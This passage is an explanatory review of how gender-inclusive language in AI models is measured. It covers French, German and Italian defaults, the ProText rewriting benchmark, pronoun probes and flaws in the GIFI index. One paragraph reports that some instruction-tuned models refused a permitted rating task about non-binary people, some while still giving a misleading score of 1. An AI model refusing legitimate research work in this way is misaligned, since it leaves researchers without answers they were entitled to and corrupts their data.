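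In a second experiment, Trinley and colleagues switched off attention heads, the components that carry information from earlier words to later ones. They first identified heads that helped retrieve the technician's own pronoun. When they switched off 11 of these, the accuracy of the smallest model, OLMo 2 1B, fell from 94% to 16%. Switching off 11 heads at random lowered accuracy by only 7 percentage points.

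Other heads copied the other person's pronoun. In Qwen2.5 7B, switching off one of them raised accuracy from 46% to 90%. The model already had the information it needed, but the copying head was overriding it. Llama 3.1 8B also improved with its copying heads switched off, but OLMo 2 1B got worse, so this isn't a general remedy. Each of these tests used only 50 items.

The study covers only *he*, *she* and *they*, because its method needs pronouns that are single tokens. It is still unknown whether models stop using *xe* for the same reasons.

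## Scoring text written without a request for inclusive language

Most of the tests so far specify which forms the model should use, either with an instruction such as "use the schwa" or by stating someone's pronouns. Chatbot users rarely do this. They ask how a medicine works or want an email in a friendlier tone, and the model chooses how to refer to people. A model that can write inclusive forms on request may never use them unasked, so good results on these tests are weak evidence about its default behaviour.

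Models can use inclusive language much less often when the prompt doesn't request it. Nissim and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 70B to rewrite Italian sentences with the schwa, and 64% of the outputs they read replaced the gendered endings. When six other models answered ordinary French questions, fewer than 1% of each model's answers contained an explicitly inclusive form such as *il ou elle* ("he or she"). The languages and tasks differ, so the figures don't measure the gap precisely, but they are a reason to test default behaviour separately.

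### From prompts to rates

Such a test has five steps:

1. Collect prompts that leave gender open and don't mention inclusive language. "How do some medications cause weight gain?" is suitable, but a question about "my brother" isn't.
2. Find the words for people in the answers. A dictionary search isn't enough, because French *facteur* can mean a postman or a factor.
3. Set aside words for particular people whose gender the text gives. A masculine noun for a man isn't a masculine generic.
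4. Sort the remaining words into masculine generics, neutral words and explicitly inclusive forms.
5. Turn the counts into rates.

The last step can be done in more than one way. Suppose that a model writes *Les utilisateurs et les personnes âgées doivent consulter un professionnel* ("Users and elderly people should consult a professional"). Two of the three nouns for people are masculine generics, so their share is 67%. An evaluator can also count the answers that contain at least one masculine generic, in which case this answer counts the same as one with twenty.

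Counting answers has a side effect. An answer about goldfish may not mention any people, and it lowers the rate although the model never had to choose a form. The overall rate is a product:

share of answers with a masculine generic = share of answers that mention people × share of *those* answers with a masculine generic

Two models can therefore get different rates just because one of them writes about people more often.

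### Masculine generics in French answers

In *Man Made Language Models?*, Doyen and Todirascu (2025) ran this kind of test on six models from 2024 and early 2025. They took prompts from four French collections of questions and instructions, removing any that named or pointed to a particular person. One experiment used 10,000 prompts without a masculine generic ("Can goldfish survive in mint syrup?"). The other used 4,556 prompts that contained one, such as a question about how to become a *sauveteur* ("lifeguard").

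To find the words for people, they compiled a list of 16,652 French nouns from dictionaries and databases. They then used GPT-4o mini to classify whether each noun referred to a person in context. Its classifications agreed closely with those of human annotators on a sample of 2,013 nouns (Cohen's kappa of 0.855).

The table gives the percentage of answers with at least one masculine generic. The two bottom rows are answers that people wrote, one set for the Open Assistant project and the other by French Wikipedia users:

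| Writer | Prompts without a masculine generic: all answers | Only answers that mention people | Prompts with a masculine generic: all answers | Only answers that mention people |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 26.7 | 69.1 | 78.8 | 94.3 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 27.6 | 75.6 | 75.4 | 92.1 |
| GPT-4o mini | 30.0 | 73.6 | 80.8 | 94.5 |
| Llama 3 8B | 26.8 | 72.1 | 71.9 | 95.0 |
| Ministral 8B | 26.6 | 75.8 | 79.8 | 96.4 |
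| Mistral Small 3 | 27.7 | 72.4 | 84.7 | 96.2 |
| Average of the models | 27.6 | 73.1 | 78.6 | 94.7 |
| People, Open Assistant | 22.9 | 73.9 | – | – |
| People, Wikipedia | 30.9 | 72.8 | – | – |

Doyen and Todirascu's main figures are the average shares of answers containing masculine generics, which were 27.6% in the first experiment and 78.6% in the second, where the prompts also contained one. The rate nearly tripled mostly because more answers mentioned people, as they naturally would when the question was about lifeguards, for example. Dividing the columns shows that about 38% of answers mentioned people in the first experiment and about 83% in the second. Among those answers, the rate rose from 73% to 95%, which includes any that only repeated a masculine generic such as *sauveteur* ("lifeguard") from the question.

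The same division changes the comparison with human writers. The Open Assistant answers have a lower overall rate than those of every model, but only because fewer of them mention people (about 31%). In answers that do mention people, the human writers used masculine generics about as often as the models did. As a share of nouns for people, masculine generics were slightly less common in the models' answers (54 to 59%) than in the two human collections (61% and 65%). These models therefore seem to use masculine generics much as French speakers do.

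The exact percentages are uncertain, partly because the detector overcounts masculine generics. The words it counted most often in the second experiment include *homme* ("man"), with 3,589 occurrences, and *monsieur* ("mister"), with 1,667, but *monsieur* is never generic and *homme* often isn't. Doyen and Todirascu also discarded answers with masculine words for specific men. This removed 28% to 66% of each model's answers in the first experiment but no more than about 2% in the second. The models' rates in the first experiment therefore come from different sets of prompts, and the two experiments aren't strictly comparable.

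The finding that explicitly inclusive forms are rare is more reliable. In the first experiment, their rate ranged from 0.1% of answers for Ministral to 0.9% for Llama. No model used a neopronoun such as *iel* except to explain what it was. Between 9% and 13% of answers contained a neutral noun, usually *personne*. The detector only looks for a few common neutral nouns, so it probably misses less obvious ones like *lectorat* ("readership").

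Some of the few inclusive forms were also wrong. Llama began a letter to a teacher with *Cher/e Monsieur(e)*, although the feminine of *Monsieur* is *Madame*. In a vocabulary list it gave *mari(e)* for "husband/wife", but the French for "wife" is *femme*.

### Defaults in German and Italian

*Tackling the Generic Masculine* (Schmidt and Hess, 2026) describes a similar test for German. Its 150 prompts cover 50 situations, each written in a masculine, a feminine and a neutral version. An English equivalent would be asking for the daily tasks of an actor, an actress and a performer. Mistral 7B, a small open-weight model, wrote the answers. An LLM judge, Llama 3.3 70B, labelled each answer masculine, feminine, neutral or mixed, where "mixed" covers paired forms and forms like *Lehrer\*innen*.

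Only 12% of the answers were neutral or mixed. Two thirds of the prompts already contain a gendered word, so this figure doesn't quite measure default behavior. A gendered answer to a question about an actress isn't a mistake, and a model that always followed the prompt would score 33%.

Twelve per cent of the 150 answers is 18. Even if all 18 were replies to the 50 neutral prompts, 64% of those prompts would have received a reply that was neither neutral nor inclusive. When Schmidt and Hess added a system prompt (a standing instruction that precedes the user's message) asking for neutral wording, the score rose to 42%. The same small model could therefore write neutral German far more often than it did by default.

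For *You'll be a nurse, my son!*, Ducel, Névéol and Fort (2024) had language models write more than 4,100 cover letters in Italian and over 52,000 in French. Cover letters are in the first person, so an Italian applicant who writes "I am interested" has to choose between the masculine *interessato* and the feminine *interessata*. Masculine markers were eight times as common as feminine ones in Italian and twice as common in French. Feminine markers mostly appeared in letters for jobs involving care, children or physical appearance.

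These ratios compare only masculine and feminine markers, so they don't measure how often a letter avoided gender altogether. But they show that a model can default to one gender for the person it is writing for. This may annoy a user more than a masculine plural in an answer about consumers, because a woman who gets a letter written in the masculine has to correct the masculine endings before she can send it.

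### Gender added while rewriting

When a model rewrites a text, an evaluator can compare the output with the input to see whether the model has specified a person's gender where the input did not. This comparison isn't possible in free writing, where the model makes up the people.

*ProText* (Kotek, Sonnenberg and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark created at Apple for this kind of scoring. A hundred native English speakers wrote its 640 short texts, which average 66 words and are mostly in the style of messages and emails. Each text is about one main person, identified by a name, an occupation, a title such as "Mrs." or a kinship term such as "husband". The writers worked from lists of nouns that people associate with men, with women or with neither, and referred to the person as *he*, *she* or *they*, or used no pronoun. One text, for example, refers to a firefighter as *she*.

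The benchmark has a policy for which changes a model may make:

| Change | Example | Allowed? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Keep to the gender cues in the input | The firefighter stays *she*. | Yes |
| Leave out the pronouns | "She is ready" becomes "The firefighter is ready". | Yes |
| Use a neutral pronoun | *She* becomes *they*. | Yes |
| Add a gendered pronoun that the input doesn't have | A social worker with no pronoun becomes *she*. | No |
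| Switch to a different gender | The firefighter becomes *he*. | No |

Kotek and colleagues call the addition of a gendered pronoun "gendering", including when *he* or *she* replaces *they*. Adding a gendered pronoun to an input that has no pronoun is a gender assumption, and replacing *they* with one is also misgendering.

In late April 2025, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash rewrote every text twice, once in a journalistic style and once to make it funnier. Neither prompt mentioned gender. When the input used *he* or *she*, the models misgendered the main person in fewer than 5% of cases. When the input used *they* or no pronoun, the models often added a gendered pronoun. If the noun had a gender stereotype, the pronoun followed it, so a nurse became *she* and a doctor became *he*. For nouns without one, such as "healthcare worker", *he* was more common.

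One input is about a Mrs. Thompson, who has planned an event and whom the writer calls *they*. This is a sentence from it, with GPT-4o's journalistic version:

| | Text |
| --- | --- |
| Input | "They've been on top of everything, making sure it's all smooth sailing." |
| Output | "she has meticulously managed all details, leaving no room for error" |

The input later quotes a colleague who also calls Mrs. Thompson *they*. GPT-4o left that quotation unchanged, so its article uses both *she* and *they* for the same person.

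The policy allows pronouns that fit the available gender cues, which include "Mrs." and "husband". If a text mentions "my husband" without a pronoun, most readers would accept *he* in a rewrite, but the scoring seems to count any gendered pronoun that the input lacked as an error. Titles and kinship terms had the highest error rates, and some of those errors may be changes that nobody would object to. The Mrs. Thompson example is a real error because the writer had used *they* throughout. The results for names and occupations are easier to interpret.

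The policy is too lenient in another way, because it always accepts a neutral pronoun. Given a text about a florist and "his card", Gemini changed the pronoun to *they*. Kotek and colleagues found such changes only where the pronoun went against the noun's gender stereotype or the noun had no such stereotype. Gemini could therefore replace *he* for a florist but kept it for a firefighter, and the benchmark scores both as correct. An evaluator could reveal the difference by counting changes from *he* or *she* to *they* separately for each kind of noun.

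Kotek and colleagues also read the outputs for problems outside the main score and found some in 2.2% of the data. One text said that Eli Thompson had cooked dinner for "the husband", and GPT-4o changed this to "her husband", apparently reflecting the assumption that anyone with a husband is a woman. The models also assigned a gender to some of the writers, and in one text "salesperson" became "salesman". In another, a neighbour called Mr. Jackson, whom the writer referred to as *they*, became "the Jacksons". Here the model treated singular *they* as plural, an error that the usual pronoun tests can't detect.

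### Whether models treat a neutral form as neutral

Human readers often picture men even when the wording is neutral, and a model might do something similar. If it writes "the athletes" and then continues as though they were all men, a test that checks only the word "athletes" would miss the problem.

Bartl, Murphy and Leavy (2025), in *Adapting Psycholinguistic Research for LLMs*, tested this with pairs of sentences. The first sentence introduces people with a masculine, feminine or neutral noun, for example "The athletes were waiting on the steps." The second begins "It was obvious that some of the", and the researchers recorded the model's probability for *men*, *women* and *people* as the next word. In a singular version, they compared the probabilities of *he*, *she* and *they*. They combined 44 sentence frames with 34 sets of plural nouns and 37 sets of singular nouns.

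They tested six models in English, of which Qwen2.5 32B was the largest. It usually gave the highest probability to the word that matched the noun, so *women* was the likeliest word after "sportswomen" and *people* after "athletes". The bias appeared in the remaining options:

| Noun in the opening sentence | Comparison | Ratio of probabilities |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Neutral plural ("athletes") | *men* to *women* | 3.0 |
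| Feminine plural ("sportswomen") | *men* to *people* | 1.3 |
| Neutral singular ("athlete") | *he* to *they* | 8.7 |
| Feminine singular ("sportswoman") | *he* to *they* | 1.4 |

(Bartl and colleagues write that *he* was 88% more likely than *they* after a neutral singular noun. Their own ratio of 0.12 means that *they* was 88% *less* likely than *he*, which is a much bigger difference.)

The singular result is more worrying for inclusive language because the model preferred *he* to both *she* and *they* after a noun that shows no gender. This fits the ProText finding that models tended to add *he* when the noun had no gender stereotype.

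In German, the researchers tested one model, Leo Mistral 7B, with ten nouns in eight forms each, including paired forms, the colon and the gender star. *Männer* ("men") was more probable than *Frauen* ("women") or *Personen* ("persons") after every form, even the feminine. The choice among these three words explained 33% of the variation in the log probabilities, and whether the word matched the form in the opening sentence explained only 5%. The opening form had a much larger effect on Qwen in the English plural, where the match explained 19% of the variation and the choice of word explained 3%.

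*Einige Männer* ("some men") could be a more common phrase than *einige Personen*, which would raise its probability after any opening sentence. Part of the German result may therefore be unrelated to how the model interprets the forms, and the differences between the forms are more informative than the overall level. Every inclusive form made *Frauen* and *Personen* more likely than the masculine generic did, and the gender star raised *Frauen* the most. Brohmer and colleagues' human participants also named more women after the star than after the masculine.

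Bartl and colleagues then let the models write the continuation. In English, 396 of 630 continuations referred back to the same people, and these nearly always matched the noun's gender. In German, 100 of 160 did, and inclusive forms mostly led to neutral wording, partly because the model often repeated the phrase. The strong preference for *Männer* largely disappeared. A word can be the most probable of three options and still rarely appear in the output, because the model can produce thousands of others. An evaluator who wants to know what users will see should give more weight to the written text than to the probabilities.

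### Descriptions without gender words

Accessibility and AI fairness researchers have proposed that systems describing a photograph should mention only visible features, such as "short hair", and not guess a person's gender. A scorer that looks for pronouns and gendered nouns would classify such a description as neutral. *How Humans and LLMs Read Gender into "Gender-Neutral" Physical Descriptions* (Wan, Lin and Kreiss, 2026) tested whether readers also interpret these descriptions as neutral.

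They collected 316 descriptions, such as "a chiseled jawline" and "an hourglass figure". They then asked 304 people in the United States to rate, from 1 to 7, how likely someone would be to say that a woman, a man or a non-binary person has each feature. Each participant rated a given feature for only one of the three, so nobody compared the genders directly. Participants associated 53% of the descriptions significantly more strongly with one gender than with the others.

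The 53% figure depends heavily on which descriptions are in the list. Language models suggested 170 of them, human participants suggested 50, and 96 came from novels. The participants had just rated how strongly they associated people in pictures with each gender, which may have drawn their attention to gendered features. Among their descriptions, a feature that raters considered typical of women was usually untypical of men, with a correlation of −0.61. For the features from novels, the correlation was +0.27, so features typical of one gender tended to be typical of the other. The figure shows that descriptions can reveal a gender even after every *he* and *she* is removed, but it doesn't mean that half the descriptions in ordinary text do.

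Wan and colleagues asked 16 models the same question and compared their answers with the average human ratings. The correlation was highest for Claude Opus 4.6 (0.67) and lowest for GPT-OSS-20B (0.17). The models mostly gave ratings between 3 and 5, whereas people used the whole scale. If used to judge how gendered a description sounds, the models would therefore tend to underrate the strongest cases.

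Some models also declined to answer, mainly when the question was about non-binary people. Almost all of these refusals came from Gemini 3 Flash and from open models trained to follow instructions. The base versions of those open models rarely refused, so the later training is the likely cause. A few refusals gave a rating of 1, "not likely at all", along with an objection to the question. An evaluator who reads only the number would mistake the objection for a very strong opinion.

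A model trained on the human ratings is an alternative to a general-purpose judge. Wan and colleagues trained one, based on OLMo 2 7B, that reached a correlation of 0.76 on descriptions it hadn't seen. It could supplement a search for gendered words, although it reflects only American readers' associations.

### Stories about animals

A large set of stories can be skewed even if each story is acceptable by itself. In *Neutrality Bites*, Finkley, Li and Walsh (2026) looked for such a skew in stories about talking animals, where nothing in the prompt suggests a gender and developers are less likely to have trained the model for the situation.

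The researchers' prompt gave the start of a story in which an animal says that it must go somewhere and then arrives, and asked the model to continue in up to three sentences. They varied the animal (seven kinds), the place (a farm, kitchen, river or store) and the temperature, a setting that controls how random the output is. They repeated each combination 50 times, which produced 23,800 stories from six models. A program then identified which pronouns referred to the animal. Its average F1 was 0.95 on 200 stories that the researchers labelled by hand.

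In the table, "neutral" covers stories that use a neutral pronoun and stories that only repeat the animal's name. The last column doesn't come from the paper. It gives feminine animals as a share of all animals with a gender:

| Writer | Neutral | Masculine | Feminine | Feminine share of gendered animals |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OLMo 3 7B | 85.3% | 11.5% | 3.2% | 22% |
| Mistral Medium 3.1 | 71.9% | 27.9% | 0.2% | 1% |
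| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 62.0% | 34.3% | 3.8% | 10% |
| GPT-4o | 57.0% | 40.2% | 2.8% | 7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 35.6% | 62.7% | 1.7% | 3% |
| GPT-5.1 | 33.0% | 65.2% | 1.8% | 3% |
| All models | 57.2% | 40.6% | 2.2% | 5% |
| People | 46.7% | 39.8% | 13.4% | 25% |

Only 513 of the 23,800 animals were feminine, and more than half of those were cats. Bears were feminine in 8 of 3,400 stories. The place and the temperature made little difference.

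The human figures come from 1,327 readers of *The Pudding*, an online magazine, who completed nearly the same story for the magazine. They were not a representative sample, and they only got the river version. Finkley and colleagues calculate that the models were six times less likely than people to create a feminine animal, but that compares the models' stories in all four places with human stories set at a river. In the models' river stories, 2.8% of the animals were feminine, so the difference is a little under fivefold when both sets of stories are set at a river.

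Finkley and colleagues argue that developers who aim for neutrality may help erase women from stories. The table supports this only in part. Mistral fits the argument well, since most of its animals were neutral and almost none were feminine. But OLMo was the most neutral model, and its few gendered animals were split between masculine and feminine almost as evenly as those that people wrote. GPT-5.1 and Gemini were the least neutral, and nearly all their gendered animals were masculine. An evaluator should report both how often a model avoids gender and how it divides the remaining characters, since the two seem to be separate.

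The neutral stories are also weak evidence about inclusive language for people. English speakers commonly call an animal *it*, and that was the models' usual neutral pronoun. Singular *they* appeared in only two of the 23,800 stories, and in one of those the pronoun referred to a human side character. Most people would find being called *it* insulting, so a model writing about a human character of unknown gender would have to use another strategy.

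## Checking whether a score measures what it claims

A program can calculate a score correctly and still measure something other than what the score's name implies. In Bartl and colleagues' German test, for instance, the word probabilities suggested a strong preference for men, but this largely disappeared when the model wrote its own sentences.

A score is valid if it measures what it is supposed to measure. One way to check this is to compare two tests meant to measure the same thing. If they give similar results for the same models and items, they have convergent validity. If they don't, at least one of them is measuring something else.

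### The same items, scored in two ways

Subramonian, Gautam and colleagues (2025), in *Agree to Disagree?*, ran this check on three tests of misgendering: the gap-filling tests MISGENDERED and RUFF, and the free-text test TANGO. They converted each dataset so that both methods could score the same items, then tested six open models.

In one of their examples, the same model fails the probability version of a test and passes the free-text version. The passage is about Reise, who uses *xe/xem/xyrs* and is "very stoic". In the probability version, the next sentence is "___ rarely showed any emotion", and the model preferred *He*. In the free-text version, the model continued the passage itself and wrote "Xe would never cry".

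For TANGO, the conversion went the other way. It built the sentences with gaps out of the models' own continuations.

The two methods conflicted on 20.2% of items, and on 24.2% of those with *xe*. (In the conference slides, Subramonian and colleagues show the 20.2% under the conversion used for MISGENDERED and RUFF, so it may not describe TANGO, where the methods agreed more often.)

Some of the conflict comes from random variation in the generated text. The models wrote five continuations for each item. The researchers scored each one 1 if it was correct and 0 if it was not, then calculated the standard deviation of the five scores. The standard deviation is zero if all five scores match and highest if they split three to two. Results for *xe* were the least stable, so a single continuation is an especially poor guide to how a model refers to people who use that pronoun.

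### Why high agreement can mean very little

A conflict rate of 20% means that the methods agree on 80% of items, which sounds respectable. But two methods that mostly answer "correct" will agree most of the time even if they have nothing to do with each other. Subramonian and colleagues therefore also calculated the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for no association and −1 for perfect disagreement. With *a* for the number of items that both methods mark correct, *d* for those that both mark incorrect, and *b* and *c* for the two kinds of conflict, it is

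(*ad* − *bc*) / √((*a* + *b*)(*c* + *d*)(*a* + *c*)(*b* + *d*))

Here are two invented sets of 100 items:

| | Both correct | Only probabilities correct | Only free text correct | Both incorrect | Agreement | Correlation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Set 1 | 81 | 9 | 9 | 1 | 82% | 0.00 |
| Set 2 | 41 | 9 | 9 | 41 | 82% | 0.64 |

In the first set, the model gets 90 of the 100 items right on each test. Its free text is right in 81 of the 90 cases where it passes the probability test and in 9 of the 10 where it fails, which is 90% either way. The result of one test therefore doesn't help predict the result of the other, even though the two agree on 82% of items and give the same accuracy. In the second set, an item that fails one test is much more likely to fail the other.

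Subramonian and colleagues found correlations near zero for MISGENDERED and RUFF, so the real data looked more like the first set. The correlations for TANGO were moderate. They point out that a model would be unlikely to write the sentences in MISGENDERED itself. A preference for *He* in "___ rarely showed any emotion" may therefore matter little. TANGO's gaps come from sentences that the model did write, which makes the comparison fairer. It is also somewhat circular, because a model that has just written *xe* in a sentence will usually assign *xe* a high probability there.

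A good score on a gap-filling test is therefore weak evidence that a chatbot will use someone's pronouns correctly in conversation, though none of this shows that the free-text result is the right one.

### What people found in 2,400 outputs

Subramonian and colleagues also had people check 2,400 of the generated texts for misgendering. The first-pronoun rule misses any error after the first pronoun. If a model writes "Reise packed xyr bag, and then he left", the rule counts the text as correct because it stops at *xyr*. Using an LLM judge instead doesn't easily solve the problem, because it can fail on neopronouns and on some names.

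The annotators also looked for gendered words other than pronouns. A text that calls someone who uses *xe* "a talented actress" would still get full marks on a pronoun test if all its pronouns were right. Subramonian and colleagues note that RUFF doesn't use personal names. It refers to people by roles such as "the accountant", and a model is probably less likely to add a word like "actress" when given a role than when given a name such as Sophia.

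The other complication is pronoun avoidance. It can be very common: in a separate test, Shan, Diana and Zhou (2025), in *Gender Inclusivity Fairness Index (GIFI)*, found no pronoun in almost half of the continuations by Gemini 1.5 Pro, a 2024 model from Google. How an evaluator counts these outputs can decide the result. Suppose that a model writes 100 texts, with the right pronoun in 40, a wrong one in 10 and none in 50:

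| Treatment of texts without a pronoun | Accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| Count them as correct | 90% |
| Leave them out | 80% |
| Count them as incorrect | 40% |

Subramonian and colleagues' automatic scoring counts a text without pronouns as correct, since it doesn't misgender anyone with a pronoun. Shan and colleagues count such a text as a failure, because they test whether a model can use the pronouns. Both choices are defensible, but a score of 90% from one study and a score of 40% from the other may reflect identical behaviour.

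Subramonian and colleagues recommend choosing an evaluation method that resembles the final use, so a product that writes free text should be tested on free text. They also want evaluators to check for pronoun avoidance and other gendered words, as well as the pronouns themselves. Finally, they ask that the people most affected by misgendering help define it and build the datasets.

### An index with seven components

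Following Subramonian and colleagues' advice produces several separate results for each model. Shan and colleagues instead combined seven scores into one number, the Gender Inclusivity Fairness Index. Each score runs from 0 to 1, where 1 is the fairest, and the index is their unweighted average multiplied by 100. It covers English and uses eleven pronoun sets: *he*, *she*, *they* and eight neopronouns.

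The table describes the components and gives the lowest and highest scores among the 22 models tested. In the formulas, σ is the standard deviation and μ the mean of a model's accuracies on the eleven sets:

| Component | What the model does | Score | Lowest | Highest |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pronoun recognition | Continues a sentence that uses one of the sets | 1 / (1 + σ/μ) | 0.27 | 0.80 |
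| Sentiment neutrality | Continues sentences that differ only in the pronoun | 1 − average deviation in sentiment | 0.65 | 0.83 |
| Non-toxicity | The same | 1 − average deviation in toxicity | 0.81 | 0.96 |
| Counterfactual fairness | The same | Share of pairs of continuations with similar meanings | 0.25 | 0.99 |
| Stereotypical association | Continues sentences such as "My friend likes running" | 1 − squared deviation from equal use of pronouns | 0.12 | 0.72 |
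| Occupational fairness | Continues sentences such as "My friend is a doctor" | The same | 0.08 | 0.59 |
| Performance equality | Solves maths problems about a person, with each set in turn | 1 / (1 + σ/μ) | 0.53 | 0.99 |

Only some of these components are about inclusive language. The maths component, for instance, tests whether a model has trouble with a problem when the person in it is called *xe*. That is worth knowing, but it concerns how the model treats a person rather than the words it uses.

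A score's label can also mislead. "Non-toxicity" measures how much toxicity varies between pronouns, so a model that produced equally toxic text for every pronoun would get a perfect score.

### Testing pronoun recognition by calculation

Invented accuracies show how the recognition formula behaves:

| Model | Accuracy on *he*, *she* and *they* | Accuracy on the eight neopronouns | Mean accuracy | Recognition score |
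| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 10% | 10% | 10% | 1.00 |
| B | 95% | 60% | 70% | 0.82 |
| C | 47.5% | 30% | 35% | 0.82 |

Model A is wrong nine times out of ten for everybody. Its standard deviation is zero, so it gets a perfect score of 1 / (1 + 0) = 1. Model B is better for every user but scores lower because its accuracy varies more. Its σ is 0.156 and its μ is 0.695, so σ/μ is 0.224 and the score is 1 / (1 + 0.224) = 0.82. Model C has half of B's accuracy on every set but gets the same score, because halving the accuracies halves both σ and μ and leaves their ratio unchanged.

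Shan and colleagues wanted the score to reflect accuracy as well as evenness, because discussing fairness is less useful if a model can't follow anyone's pronouns. Dividing by the mean partly achieves this. If two models have the same standard deviation, the more accurate one scores higher. But the formula doesn't penalise a model that is equally bad at everything.

The published results show the same effect, though no real model was as extreme as A. Zephyr, a small open model, had a lower mean accuracy on pronouns than GPT-2 (0.19 against 0.22) but a higher recognition score (0.40 against 0.27). On the maths problems, which are scored with the same formula, LLaMA 2 solved about 14% and scored 0.81 for performance equality. Shan and colleagues acknowledge that a model can be "uniformly incorrect" and separately counted the problems that each model got wrong with every pronoun, but the index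 doesn't use those counts.

Much of this problem would be fixed by reporting mean accuracy, preferably alongside accuracy on the pronoun set the model handles worst. Model A would then score 10% on both measures, and Model B would have a mean of 70% and a lowest accuracy of 60%.

### Testing occupational fairness by calculation

For each occupation, the researchers have the model continue the sentence several times and work out what share of the pronouns belongs to each set. They leave out *they*, so ten sets remain, and the ideal share for each is a tenth. If a model writes *he* half the time and *she* half the time, its score for that occupation is

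1 − [2 × (0.5 − 0.1)² + 8 × (0 − 0.1)²] = 1 − (0.32 + 0.08) = 0.60

| Pronouns for one occupation | Score |
| --- | --- |
| Always *he* | 0.10 |
| *He* and *she* equally often | 0.60 |
| All ten sets equally often | 1.00 |
| Always *they* | Undefined, because no counted pronoun remains |

To get a perfect score, a model would have to call as many doctors *thon* as *she*. The highest score a model can get using only *he* and *she* depends on how many neopronouns are on the list. It would be 1.0 with none, and it falls to 0.6 with eight and 0.55 with eighteen. Adding new pronouns to the framework would therefore lower the scores of models whose output hadn't changed, though Shan and colleagues present the ability to add them as an advantage.

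The formula does correctly treat each occupation separately, so a model that made every plumber a man and every nurse a woman would get 0.10, even if men and women were equally common overall.

Shan and colleagues treat equal use of all pronoun sets as the absence of bias. They left out *they* because most models produce it very often, which they thought would skew the results. This reason is hard to accept because *they* rarely made up more than 10% of the pronouns in their own occupation test, and Shan and colleagues criticise the models for using it too little. A developer who responded by making a model use *they* more often would not improve its score on this component, even though singular *they* is the most widely accepted way to write about a doctor whose gender nobody has mentioned.

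Some of the published scores are also impossible under the printed formula. No model wrote a neopronoun in these two tests, so every score should fall between 0.10 and 0.60. But Gemini 1.5 Flash and LLaMA 4 score 0.08 for occupations, and Phi-3, a small model from Microsoft, scores 0.72 for stereotypes. Including *they* would raise the ceiling to about 0.76, which would explain Phi-3's score but not the 0.08. The actual calculation must therefore differ from the description somewhere.

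The paper's main text correctly treats a high stereotype score as fair, but its appendix describes Phi-3's 0.72 as a sign of strong stereotyping. An index this easy to misread should be reported with more than a single number for each model.

### What drives the ranking

GPT-4o scored highest with 73, followed by Claude 3 Haiku with 71 and DeepSeek V3 with 70. Vicuna, a small open model, came last with 49. These models are all old now, and the ranking is mainly interesting for how it was produced.

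An average gives every component the same weight on paper, but components that hardly vary can't change the order. Sentiment neutrality and non-toxicity each account for less than three points of difference on the index between the best and the worst model. Counterfactual fairness accounts for more than ten. The last column below recalculates the index without it:

| Model | Index | Pronoun recognition | Counterfactual fairness | Stereotypes | Occupations | Index without counterfactual fairness |
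| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 73 | 0.76 | 0.86 | 0.37 | 0.41 | 71 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 71 | 0.67 | 0.87 | 0.31 | 0.42 | 68 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 70 | 0.67 | 0.89 | 0.56 | 0.18 | 67 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 67 | 0.80 | 0.63 | 0.34 | 0.17 | 67 |
| Phi-3 | 63 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.72 | 0.59 | 70 |
| GPT-2 | 55 | 0.27 | 0.32 | 0.64 | 0.57 | 59 |

Removing one component of the score moves Phi-3 from eleventh place to second. Claude 4 Sonnet was the best of the 22 models at recognising pronouns but finished behind the older, smaller Claude 3 Haiku, mostly because of Sonnet's scores on counterfactual fairness and occupations.

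To measure counterfactual fairness, the researchers change the pronoun in a prompt, let the model continue both versions, and compare the meanings of the two continuations. The models wrote at a temperature of 0.95, where even two continuations of an identical prompt can differ in meaning. The formula doesn't subtract this ordinary variation, so a model whose continuations vary little will look fair and one whose continuations vary more will look biased, whether or not the pronoun had any influence.

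Variety has the opposite effect on the stereotype and occupation scores, which reward a model for switching between pronouns. This may be why GPT-2, a 2019 model that struggles to stay on topic, is second best on both. Across the 22 models, counterfactual fairness and stereotypical association have a correlation of −0.68, calculated from the published scores. Averaging components that move in opposite directions produces a number in the middle that is hard to interpret.

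A model's rank can also depend on the measuring tool. Shan and colleagues repeated the sentiment component with a second sentiment program and found broadly similar results, with a correlation of 0.785, but DeepSeek V3 rose from 21st to 11th on this component and Qwen 3 fell from 10th to 19th.

### Rankings from different bias tests

This problem affects more than one index. In *Bias Audits Detect Bias but Disagree on Ranking*, Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026) ran ten tests of occupational gender bias on ten models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash. Eight found bias. The other two were no longer informative because the models nearly always gave the neutral answer.

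The eight tests gave inconsistent rankings of how biased the models were. Kendall's *W*, which is 1 when all rankings are identical and close to 0 when they are unrelated, was 0.07, below the 0.12 that random rankings would have averaged. The direction of the bias also differed between tests. Models mostly favoured women when forced to choose between candidates, but their free text tended to follow traditional stereotypes.

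The tests may disagree because the ten models are too similar to rank. To check this, Guey and colleagues added six older or smaller models. In several tests, the two halves of the test then ranked the models more similarly. The different tests still didn't agree with each other, which suggests that they measure different things. However, the study could have missed a weak agreement because it had so few models and only 12 to 40 items per test.

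Asgari, Wu and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion in *Quantifying Metric and Model Agreement in Bias Evaluation of Large Language Models*, using eight models and seven measures of bias. Even measures of the same type, such as two that use probabilities, often gave unrelated results.

These tests measure bias in general, and nobody seems to have run the same comparison on tests of inclusive language. There is little reason to expect those tests to agree better, since they differ even in how they treat a missing pronoun. A claim that one model is more inclusive than another should name the task and the score.

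### A checklist for evaluators

1. Does the test resemble the real use? A company whose product rewrites emails should score rewritten emails. Most of Shan and colleagues' prompts are sentences or fragments for the model to continue, a task that chatbot users rarely set. When they tried DeepSeek R1, a model trained to reason step by step, it stopped to question whether "Sophia" and "his" belonged together and often didn't continue the sentence at all. They left it out of the ranking. Its behaviour shows that the format didn't suit the model, but not how it would treat Sophia's pronouns in an email.

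2. Did the model answer each prompt several times? If a model gets someone's pronouns right in 80% of its answers, a single answer will usually look fine. Over ten independent answers, however, the chance of at least one error is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89%. An evaluator should report how much the results vary between runs as well as the average. Shan and colleagues gave no margin of error for the index, so it is unclear whether a difference of one or two points means anything.

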